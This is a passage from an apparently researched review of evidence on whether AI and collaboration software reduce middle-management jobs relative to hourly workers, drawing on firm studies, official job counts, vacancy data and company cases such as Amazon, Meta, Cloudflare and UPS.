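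Gulati and colleagues studied firms that adopted Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen. These programs let a team plan its tasks and see everyone's progress, but they are not AI. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter from the first year it advertised a job that required one of the programs. They matched 622 adopters with 941 firms that never adopted but were in the same industry and similar in size, age, profitability and number of business lines. They then compared the two groups from four years before adoption to four years after.

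Managerial intensity at the adopters fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to the matched firms, or about 3% of the sample average of 25.2%. When Gulati and colleagues also counted the next level down, which includes first-line supervisors, the fall was 1.7 points, though from a higher starting point.

Firms that adopted AI increased their number of managers, gaining about 4% more managers and about 20% more other staff than matched firms. That isn't displacement, but more managers left the adopting firms than would have otherwise, and some of them may have lost their jobs while the total grew.

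Firms chose whether to adopt the software, so something else about the adopters could explain the change. Among other checks, Gulati and colleagues found no such effect from adopting Tableau, a charting program that does little to help colleagues work together, which makes it less likely that any modern software would have given the same result. They also used adoption by a firm's peers to predict its own adoption, and estimated a fall of 6.2 points, more than seven times the main estimate. That would mean task-tracking software cut managerial intensity by a quarter, which is hard to believe, so this check is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

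The study also provides little evidence about algorithmic management. Jira lets workers settle more among themselves, so they need a supervisor less. A warehouse scanner instead lets one supervisor direct more workers, who settle less among themselves. Gulati and colleagues expect both kinds of software to lower managerial intensity, but they tested only the kind that helps workers coordinate.

### More vacancies for managers

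Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues (2024), in *AI adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, reached the opposite conclusion from 375 million American job vacancies posted between 2010 and 2022. They measured a firm's AI adoption by the share of its vacancies that listed AI skills. According to *AI is increasing demand for managers*, a summary by co-author Giné (2024), when this share rose by one percentage point, the firm posted 2.5% to 7.5% more vacancies for managers, and managers' share of its vacancies rose by 0.4% to 1.4%.

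Giné's explanation is that people have to decide what an AI system should do, fit it into existing work and check its results. The increase was largest in manufacturing. The working paper stated that AI "drives" demand for managers, but the journal version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, describes only an association between AI and vacancies for managers.

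Startups Magazine's *AI makes companies hire more managers* reports the working paper's finding that a one-percentage-point rise in AI's share of vacancies was associated with a fall of up to 8% in all vacancies and of 13% in vacancies outside AI and management. These firms were looking for more managers and fewer of most other workers, the opposite of the pattern expected if middle managers were displaced before manual and service workers.

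But the way the study measures adoption could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a firm advertises 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are for AI specialists and 200 are for managers. The next year, sales are weak, and the firm advertises the same number of AI and manager jobs but cuts the other 790 to 395, for a total of 605. AI's share of its vacancies rises from 1% to 1.7% and managers' share from 20% to 33%, although the firm has done nothing new with AI. This can't explain why the number of vacancies for managers also rose.

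Vacancies can also rise even if the number of managers doesn't, because firms post them to replace people who leave. If a firm has 100 managers and ten leave each year, it posts ten vacancies to stay the same size. If 15 leave, it posts 15, and a researcher who measures demand by counting vacancies would record a 50% rise, though the firm still has 100 managers. Departures did rise in the firms that Gulati and colleagues studied.

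Some of the advertised managers may not manage anyone. Ewens and Giroud cite research on firms that hand out managerial titles to avoid paying overtime. In the journal version of the vacancy study, firms with more AI asked their managers less often for skills in budgeting, planning and staff management, and more often for creativity, sales and dealing with stakeholders, which would be unusual requirements for a shift manager.

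In a separate analysis of vacancies, the OECD found that over about a decade, the share asking for management, business, digital or cognitive skills fell by more than three percentage points at workplaces highly exposed to AI, relative to similar workplaces that were less exposed. This suggests a fall in demand for managers, but the highly exposed workplaces may not have been using AI, and an advertisement that doesn't mention management skills may still be for a manager.

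### Data systems and robots

Italian firms added layers of hierarchy when they invested in new technology. *Firm hierarchy and emerging technologies* (Pieri, Tariq and Vatiero, 2026) uses a mandatory national survey of firms of all sizes between 2014 and 2021. It separates robots from what it calls emerging information technologies, which include internet-connected sensors, virtual reality, cloud computing, analysis of large datasets and information security. It compares how firms with and without such investments changed, giving more weight to the non-investing firms that most resembled the investing ones.

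Firms that invested in information technologies added layers, mostly of managers and middle managers, and spans of control narrowed near the top. Pieri and colleagues explain this by extending Garicano's theory. Easier communication makes it worthwhile to employ more specialists at the upper levels, and people also have to learn the new systems, which leaves supervisors less time for large teams. These results suggest that a firm that buys software to help its managers can end up with more levels of them.

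Firms that invested in robots were more likely to add a middle layer and more likely to remove a top one. Spans of control widened at the base of the hierarchy, among blue-collar and white-collar workers. Across the whole firm, the average span widened only when firms combined robots with the information technologies. Pieri and colleagues note that robots make fewer mistakes than people, but that a breakdown can be harder to resolve. They cite Tesla, which scaled back its robots and brought back human workers after Elon Musk blamed an overcomplicated robot system for its production problems.

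In *The Robot Revolution*, Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021) found a clearer loss of managers in Canada. Firms that invested in robots employed more people overall but fewer managers, and the remaining supervisors each oversaw more workers. These firms employed more low-skilled and high-skilled workers and fewer middle-skilled ones. This resembles the outcome the sequencing claim predicts, except that under that claim software displaces the managers and robots come later.

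The Canadian study attributes the loss to easier monitoring. A robot works the same way every time, so nobody has to check its effort, and its output is easy to measure. Pieri and colleagues put more weight on robots' lower error rate, which leaves managers fewer problems to solve. Both studies can be right about robots, because a firm can add a small layer of middle managers and still employ fewer managers overall.

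Neither study randomised which firms got robots. A firm that buys robots may also be reorganising in other ways, and a growing firm may buy robots because it can't find enough staff.

### Firms since ChatGPT

The studies described so far rely almost entirely on data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) covers January 2021 to February 2026. It links card and bill payments at 21,559 American firms to workforce records that Revelio Labs compiles from online profiles. It counts a firm as an adopter once the firm has paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row.

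Adopters were already growing faster than firms that never adopted, so Kharazian and colleagues compared them with firms that had not yet adopted but later did. They also split adopters by spending into heavy spenders, the top third, who initially paid about $34 per employee a month, and the rest, who paid about $3.

Over the two years after adoption, firms that spent heavily on AI had 10.2% more staff than the comparison firms. They had 12% more entry-level staff and about 7% more staff at manager level or above. Managers' share of the staff still fell by 1.5 percentage points.

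Among light spenders, the number of managers didn't change measurably, but managers' share of the staff rose by 0.7 percentage points and the entry-level share fell by 0.5. This is the reverse of the heavy spenders' pattern. If AI steadily flattened firms, light spenders should have shown a weaker version of that pattern.

The heavy spenders' growth is also suspiciously large. They had 27 employees on average, so they were paying about $900 a month for AI, yet 18 months later they were about 32% larger than the comparison suggests they would have been. More likely, many of them bought AI and hired people for the same reason, such as a new round of investment. A third of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted. The comparison with later adopters reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a firm may buy AI just when it decides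 to expand.

Ramp also has an interest in the result. It employs two of the three co-authors, sells corporate cards and payment software to the firms in the study, and benefits when those firms spend more. The third co-author works for Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. Even so, records of which firms paid for AI and when are better evidence of adoption than job advertisements.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted firms as adopters if they had advertised for people to bring generative AI into the business. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Most of the fall came from slower hiring, with few extra departures.

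Firm size may explain part of the difference. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are probably much larger than Ramp's heavy spenders, because a company with 27 staff seldom advertises for a specialist to introduce AI. Ramp's light spenders had 193 employees on average, and their mix of staff also shifted away from juniors. Basic AI has this effect in Ide and Talamàs's model because it takes over routine work and leaves the solvers in demand. But "senior" in these data includes experienced specialists who manage nobody, so neither study shows that firms kept their middle managers.

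There are some signs that firms now want less of what managers do. *Skill Deprioritization*, by Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, examines vacancies at 1,820 listed American firms in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. It compares firms whose occupations were more exposed to generative AI with those whose occupations were less exposed. At the more exposed firms, demand for coordination skills fell by 21.3%, vacancies that involved dividing up work fell by 23%, and demand for monitoring skills also fell. Demand for skills in assigning people to tasks, designing incentives and resolving conflicts did not change significantly.

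Firms could hardly have reorganised around ChatGPT within a year, and Devigili and colleagues interpret the change as a sign of what firms expected AI to do. Some of these firms may have been cutting back on office hiring anyway, since Frank and colleagues found an earlier rise in unemployment risk.

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of cause and effect, but it covers individuals instead of firms. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, gave people who maintained popular open-source projects free access to its coding assistant, Copilot. The study compared programmers just above the cut-off for free access with those just below it, who were otherwise similar. Those with Copilot did about 12% more coding and about 25% less project management, and they worked more on their own.

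If that happened inside companies, a team of programmers would need less coordination and its manager might be able to take on a second team. But open-source projects are a poor model of a company hierarchy, because the maintainers were mostly volunteers who both wrote code and organised others, and nobody was employed only to manage them. The study shows how people with two kinds of work divide their time once AI makes one of them easier. It doesn't show that the other is no longer needed.

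### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out what each study of firms used as its sign of adoption and what it found about managers.

| Study | Sign of adoption | Result for managers | Data from after 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ewens and Giroud | Vacancies for AI work | Slightly fewer layers | One year at most |
| Babina and colleagues | Vacancies for AI work | Smaller share of mid-level and senior staff | No |
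| Gulati and colleagues | Vacancies that require collaboration software | Higher number, smaller share | No |
| Alekseeva and colleagues | Vacancies that require AI skills | More vacancies | No |
| Pieri and colleagues | Investment reported in a survey | More middle layers | No |
| Dixon and colleagues | Investment in robots | Lower number | No |
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | Payments to AI vendors | Higher number, smaller share | Yes |
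| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Vacancies for staff to introduce AI | More senior staff | Yes |

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things, such as the number of management layers, managers' share of the workforce, or the number of managers. If the warehouse with 213 people dropped its two operations managers and hired two more shift leads, it would have one layer fewer but still employ 13 managers. Ewens and Giroud would record a flatter firm, while a count of all managers would show no change. Gulati and colleagues, who exclude first-line supervisors, would record a fall from three managers to one.

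The technologies also differ. Before 2022, a firm that adopted AI usually hired specialists to build a system for one purpose, such as forecasting demand, and those projects need people to run them. This is consistent with the rise in manager vacancies, especially in manufacturing. By contrast, firms can buy a language model as a subscription that anyone in the office can use. It can answer a clerk's question, so fewer problems may reach a manager.

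Earlier research on computers had similar results. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Bloom and co-authors, who found that plant managers had more direct reports at companies that used planning and design software, while workers at companies with intranets had less autonomy. Garicano's theory predicts this difference, since planning software makes knowledge easier to acquire and an intranet makes it easier to ask the boss. The Italian information technologies did some of both, and firms that bought cloud computing may have used it for either purpose.

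Growth also complicates the comparison, because larger firms need more layers of management. Ewens and Giroud found that drug companies' layers increased by about 4% after the Covid pandemic raised demand for their products. If AI helps a firm grow, it may increase the number of people each manager supervises while also adding managers, and a count of managers shows only the net effect. Comparing firms of the same size would isolate the change in people per manager, but it would miss any managerial jobs that the growth created.

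Researchers also have trouble telling which firms use AI. Kharazian and colleagues report that 18% of American businesses used it in a Census Bureau survey around the start of 2026, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put the figure at about 78% in November 2025. The surveys differ in their questions and respondents, and executives tend to work at larger firms. If staff at many supposed non-adopters use free chatbots, comparing those firms with adopters will understate any effect AI has.

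### Managers and hourly workers in the same firm

Very few of these studies follow managers and hourly workers at the same firms. Most compare managers with everyone else, so a programmer and a packer both count as non-managers. Gulati and colleagues find that adopters hired non-managers faster than managers, but the new non-managers could be mostly engineers.

CV data underrepresent manual and service workers, because cleaners and pickers are less likely than managers to have an online profile. At the median firm in Ewens and Giroud's sample, the number of profiles was about half the reported workforce. The sample leaves out most retailers, airlines and shipping companies, and many service firms, because these employ many part-time staff or have few staff with profiles. Those industries employ many of the workers who would outlast their managers if the sequencing claim were true.

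Ramp's data are also weighted towards office work. Nearly two-thirds of the heavy spenders were in information, finance or professional services, and most of the measurable growth came from information companies. But Kharazian and colleagues counted some jobs separately, and found that heavy spenders had about 6% more customer service staff and about 7% more managers than the comparison firms. The number of operations staff didn't change measurably.

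Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no fall in total vacancies at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI. Their total includes hourly jobs, but they didn't separate occupations, so a rise in vacancies for drivers could have hidden a fall for managers, or the reverse. The Census Bureau's linked records of employers and employees would cover hourly staff far better than CVs do, but they include only each person's pay, not their job or rank.

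## Job counts, layoffs and surveys of managers and hourly workers

Official statistics cover the cleaners, drivers and cooks whom online CVs miss. They don't follow individual firms, so they can test only the economy version of the sequencing claim, which is about national job totals.

### Official job counts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every year and estimates how many people work in each occupation. The table gives its estimates, in millions, for the largest group of managers and for several hourly occupations.

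| Occupation | May 2019 | May 2022 | May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General and operations managers | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Customer service representatives | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Hand labourers and freight movers | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The May 2022 count was the last before ChatGPT's release. Over the next two years, every occupation in the table grew except customer service representatives, the closest official category to call-centre staff. The number of general and operations managers rose by about 6%, slightly faster than the number of truck drivers. That growth would be surprising if middle managers were disappearing first.

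The changes since 2019 are less reliable. The Bureau changed its estimation method in 2021 and warns that the survey is not designed for comparing years. A rise of a million managers in three years probably comes more from the new method than from hiring. The survey also leaves out self-employed people, including most ride-hailing drivers.

A separate household survey counts first-line supervisors each year. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, lists 1,090,000 full-time supervisors of office and administrative staff in 2022, 1,038,000 in 2023 and 1,181,000 in 2025. Their number rose about 8% from 2022 to 2025, even though they oversee office clerks, whose work rates among the most exposed to AI. Most of the rise came in the last year, and a 10% jump in one year is partly noise in a survey of this size.

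Official job counts also give a rough idea of how many workers each supervisor directs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Summary* (2025) lists 685,140 first-line supervisors among 8.7 million production workers, or one for about 12 others. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 812,210 supervisors among 6.4 million construction and extraction jobs, or one for about seven others. If software let supervisors direct more people, the number of workers per supervisor would rise over time.

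No official count shows what share of managers are middle managers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2025 Occupation Profiles* group jobs by field of work, so a sales manager with two assistants and one who runs five regional managers have the same code. Chief executives and first-line supervisors each have their own category, but the managers between them are not separated by level. Broader series are even less useful. Full-time employment in management, professional and related occupations rose from 55.7 million to 56.1 million in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2025), but that group includes nurses, teachers and programmers. The number of middle managers could be falling even while these totals rise.

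### Payroll records by age

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track who was paid each month. Their main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors.

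Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of employed 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe young workers in exposed jobs as 19% behind because, starting from 100 in each category, their numbers would have reached 89 in exposed jobs and 110 in the rest. They found no widespread displacement across the economy. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

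Few 24-year-olds are middle managers, so the results for older workers matter more here. The table shows where some of the sample's largest occupations fall.

| Exposure group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| 5 (highest) | Customer service representatives, office clerks, purchasing managers, chief executives |
| 4 | General and operations managers, sales managers, warehouse managers, supervisors of production, office and shop workers |
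| 3 | Truck drivers, taxi drivers, supervisors of cleaners |
| 2 | Restaurant cooks, cashiers, order fillers |
| 1 (lowest) | Freight movers, cleaners, dishwashers |

Among people aged 41 to 49, employment grew by 6.5 percentage points more in group 4 than in group 1. Among those aged 35 to 40 and those 50 or older, it grew at about the same rate in both groups. So experienced workers in group 4, which includes most managers, did at least as well as workers of the same age in group 1, which includes building cleaners and freight movers.

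That is good evidence against a large fall in managers so far, though it doesn't rule out a small one. Group 4 also contains lawyers, financial analysts and graphic designers, whose growth could hide a decline among middle managers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plot marketing and sales managers separately but give no figures for them. The sample also leaves out part-time staff and has too few shops, hotels and restaurants, where many service workers are. Because it includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, its employment grew about twice as fast as American payrolls overall.

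The fall in employment among young workers came from reduced hiring. Departures from exposed jobs also fell, whereas displacement would have raised them. A firm that stops hiring junior analysts keeps its managers for now, but it will have fewer people to promote into management in ten years.

AI may not be the main cause of these declines. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. A larger government survey also shows a much smaller gap between 2022 and 2024 than the ADP data do. But the declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude and don't appear where they mostly use it for help, which suggests that AI plays some part. In the more recent usage data, sales managers are among the occupations that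 hand over the most, while marketing managers and office supervisors are among those that mainly get help.

### Vacancies for middle managers

The most widely quoted statistic about middle managers is a 42% fall in vacancies, from Revelio Labs, whose workforce records Kharazian and colleagues used. AEEN's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility* dates the fall to between April 2022 and October 2025, and uses it to help support its claim that AI removes managers' coordination work faster than warehouse work. Quartz gives the same percentage and dates it to late 2025.

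Both have the wrong year. Slashdot's *Middle Manager Hiring Has Plunged* (2024), a summary of a Business Insider article, reported on 3 December 2024 that vacancies in October were 42% below their April 2022 level. The figure therefore describes October 2024 and can't reflect anything AI has done since. The AI agents that now do much of this coordination barely existed then.

Measuring from April 2022, the peak of a hiring boom, can exaggerate how far management vacancies have fallen below normal. If a firm normally advertises 70 management jobs a month, advertised 100 at the peak and now advertises 58, its vacancies are 42% below the peak but only 17% below normal. However, according to Slashdot's summary, hiring for other positions had rebounded by then, so managers seem to have done worse than most.

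Middle managers were not the only group to do badly. Revelio Labs (2025) found that vacancies for entry-level jobs that usually require some college had fallen by more than 35% since January 2023, while vacancies for more experienced people were recovering slightly. This percentage and the one for middle managers have different start dates, so comparing them doesn't show which group lost more.

Later data are mixed. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, compared vacancies in May 2026 with January 2025. Senior vacancies had risen 13.5%, while mid-level vacancies had fallen 6.7% and entry-level vacancies, almost half of the total, had fallen 6.3%. But "mid-level" refers to experience, so it includes jobs that don't involve managing anyone.

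Revelio Labs' *AI is increasing the value of leadership* (2026) suggests the opposite. Over a year, vacancies that asked for leadership skills fell by 8%, while other vacancies fell by 20%. The share of vacancies asking for these skills rose most in middle management, by 3.2 percentage points. But more than a third of all American job advertisements now mention leadership, and most of those can't be for management jobs. The share in middle management could also rise if firms advertised half as many management jobs but asked for leadership skills in a larger proportion of them.

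Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, examined whether firms had moved their hiring away from work that AI can do. They used an AI model to list the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge which ones generative AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, firms shifted towards jobs with fewer such tasks and changed the tasks in the jobs they kept advertising. The shift came earlier among senior jobs, where changes in which jobs firms advertised accounted for about 71% of the fall in exposure to AI. Among junior jobs, changes to the tasks mattered more.

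Senior jobs were more exposed than junior ones, and advertisements for restaurant, shop and warehouse work were the least exposed. This is the closest the vacancy data come to supporting the claim that managers will be displaced before manual and service workers. But Wang and colleagues measured the mix of vacancies, so the number of senior jobs could have been rising throughout.

### Managers at listed companies

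HR Brew's *Middle managers are getting exorcised from org charts* (2025) reports the other much-quoted figure, that listed American companies employed 6.1% fewer managers in May 2025 than in May 2022. They also employed 4.6% fewer executives. HR Brew took the data from *The Wall Street Journal*, which got it from Live Data Technologies, a company that tracks people's jobs.

Most of that fall happened before 2025. Allwork.Space's *Management jobs are disappearing as companies push for cost cuts* (2024) reported a fall of about 6% since the height of pandemic hiring. Becker's Hospital Review's *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks* dates the start of that count to the end of 2021, so it overlaps heavily with the later count.

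The fall also looks smaller when compared with cuts to all white-collar staff. Xia (2025), *U.S. companies cut more workforces*, reports data from the same provider showing that listed companies cut their total white-collar staff by 3.5% over three years. At these rates, a company with 10,000 office workers, 2,000 of them managers, would be left with 9,650 office workers and 1,878 managers. Managers would go from 20% of office staff to 19.5%. The company would lose 122 managers, only 52 more than if it had cut all office staff equally.

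Becker's Hospital Review notes that some of the missing managers still work at the same companies, which moved them into jobs where they supervise no one, often against their wishes. Others may have joined private companies, which these figures leave out. Live Data covers only white-collar workers, so its figures don't show whether the same companies kept their drivers and cleaners.

Live Data also tracks who is laid off. Middle managers made up 20% of layoffs in 2019 and 32% in 2023, according to Slashdot. The consulting firm Korn Ferry gives an average of 22% for 2018 to 2022 and, in *The Great Flattening Experiment*, 29% for 2024. A share of about 30% is high, but it fell slightly from 2023 to 2024 while AI became much stronger.

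### Over-hiring, interest rates and AI

The timing of the fall in middle-manager vacancies fits over-hiring and higher interest rates better than it fits AI. Companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, vacancies for middle managers peaked in April, and ChatGPT came out in November. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, lists over-hiring and interest rates as possible causes of weak hiring in occupations exposed to AI.

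Over-hiring explains better than interest rates why managers lost more jobs than other office staff, and why vacancies for managers stayed low when others recovered. More expensive borrowing puts pressure on the whole payroll, so it doesn't explain why managers did worse. A company that doubles its staff in three years promotes many people to lead small teams, and it has too many team leaders when growth stops. Managers are also expensive, which gives a company that wants to save money another reason to cut them.

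Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs for young workers. The gap hardly changed when they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. Nobody has run the same test for managers.

According to the SIEPR brief, the unemployment rate since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of the workforce most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed. This pattern is consistent with a general slowdown. If AI had been displacing managers and other office workers in large numbers, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group.

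Managers can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their work. The SIEPR brief suggests that some companies cut staff to free up cash for AI investment, and Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* makes the same point about large technology companies. If a company dismisses 500 managers to pay for a data centre, AI is a reason for the layoffs, but it hasn't displaced the managers because no technology has taken over their tasks.

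### Amazon, Meta, Cloudflare and UPS

AEEN uses Amazon as its example to argue that managers will be displaced before warehouse workers. In a September 2024 memo, chief executive Andy Jassy told each part of the company to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15% within about six months. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, about 4% of its office staff, and another 16,000 in January 2026. The memo announcing the October cuts mentioned fewer layers and the importance of AI. Days later, Jassy told investors that the reason for the cuts was company culture, not money or, for the time being, AI.

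AEEN compares the 14,000 office jobs Amazon cut with the warehouse hires that its robotics team hoped to avoid. Amazon dismissed office staff first, but many of them were not managers. State filings for about 4,700 of the cuts show that nearly 40% of those dismissed were engineers. Far more warehouse jobs are at stake, though Amazon would reduce them by not hiring people rather than by layoffs. Nothing Amazon has published shows software doing the work of the managers who left.

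Meta, Facebook's owner, is the clearest case of over-hiring. It grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 87,000 in September 2022. It then cut 11,000 jobs, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg admitted he had expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. In March 2023, when no AI on the market could have run a manager's team, he announced 10,000 more cuts and asked many managers to return to jobs without direct reports, arguing that a flatter company is faster.

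AI is more central to Meta's more recent changes. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta's new applied AI engineering division has 50 employees for each manager. The division is a poor guide to how many managers a warehouse or hotel needs, because its staff are engineers who presumably need little day-to-day direction and use AI agents more than almost anyone.

Of these cases, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, best supports the claim that AI replaces managers. It cut about 20% of its staff in 2026 while reporting record revenue, so the layoffs were not obviously due to a shortage of money. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) quotes chief executive Matthew Prince saying that the vast majority of those laid off were "measurers", his term for middle managers and people in finance, legal, internal audit and revenue accounting. Cloudflare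 kept engineers and salespeople and had a record number of open positions.

Even so, the evidence is one executive's account of the company's decision. Prince's category includes auditors and lawyers as well as managers, so outsiders can't tell how many managers left. Cloudflare also employs hardly any manual workers, so the case compares managers with engineers.

The parcel company UPS employs many managers and many hourly workers. By October 2025 it had cut about 14,000 jobs, mostly in management, and 34,000 jobs among drivers and parcel handlers. Managers made up 29% of the losses, although they had been about a sixth of the staff at the start of 2024. UPS gave several reasons, chiefly that it had chosen to carry fewer parcels for Amazon, and it closed dozens of buildings and automated others. Managers lost a larger share of their jobs, but hourly workers lost more jobs over the same period,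 so neither group clearly went first.

Press reports can also exaggerate the cuts. HR Brew reported that Google reduced its management headcount by 35% in a year, but the Google executive who gave that figure was referring to managers of teams with fewer than three people. Many of them stayed at Google but no longer managed a team. Axios reported a 10% cut in manager and vice-president roles in 2024, which is a better measure of the overall reduction.

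### Layers and spans

Surveys of employees suggest that the cuts reach well beyond technology companies. Goldman cites a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide in which 41% said their company had trimmed its layers of management in the past year. In Korn Ferry's research, 37% of employees said they felt directionless and 43% said their leaders were not aligned, according to Lazarus (2025). Because the 41% is a share of employees rather than companies, one reorganisation at a bank with 200,000 staff could account for many of those answers. Losing three managers from one department would also count as much as removing a whole layer, and employees would rarely know whether software had played a part.

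Gallup, a polling company, asks managers how many people report to them. Lichtenberg gives the latest average as 12, nearly double the 2013 figure. A few very large teams can raise such an average substantially. If nine managers have six direct reports each and a tenth manager has 66, the average is 12.

Gusto, which runs payroll for small businesses, studied 8,500 firms. Axios reports that these firms had nearly six workers per manager, up from a little over three in 2019, which means managers' share of the workforce fell from just under 25% to about 14%. Gusto's *The Manager Mass Exodus* dates the doubling in workers per manager to between 2022 and 2024.

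Restaurants and other hospitality businesses led the change, according to Gusto's economist Nich Tremper, because wages had soared after the pandemic and interest rates had risen. Many owners did not replace managers who left, and the remaining managers took on their staff. The economy version predicts this pattern of fewer managers for each cook and waiter, and hospitality employs millions of service workers. But small restaurants did not rely on AI in 2022. Managers can evidently become scarcer relative to service workers without new technology, so it is harder to attribute the same change to software at a company that has bought some.

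### Gartner's forecast for 2026

According to CNBC's *Middle Managers Are Getting Laid Off*, the research firm Gartner forecast in October 2024 that one in five businesses would use AI to flatten their structure by 2026 and cut more than half of their current middle-management positions. That forecast is specific enough to check, but later accounts weaken it. Lichtenberg describes it as a prediction that one in five businesses plan to use AI to streamline layers, which leaves out the large cuts and would be easy to satisfy.

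Under the original version, if the businesses in question had an average number of middle managers, the country would lose more than 10% of its middle managers in about two years. By comparison, Live Data's figures show that listed companies lost 6.1% of their managers in three years, from all causes.

Census Bureau figures in the SIEPR brief suggest that Gartner's forecast has failed. About 20% of American firms use AI, so nearly all of them would have had to halve their middle management for the forecast to come true. Only 5% of firms report that AI has affected employment, and these are split evenly between gains and losses, so about 2.5% have lost jobs of any kind. Most American firms are too small to have middle managers, and Gartner was probably thinking of larger organisations. But four in five executives at larger firms surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta also said AI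 had not yet changed their headcount or productivity.

In October, business leaders were still discussing such cuts as future events. Tilo (2026), in *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*, reports a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group. Asked about the effects of adopting AI, 38% expected fewer middle managers and 36% expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders. Only 4% expected cuts among top executives.
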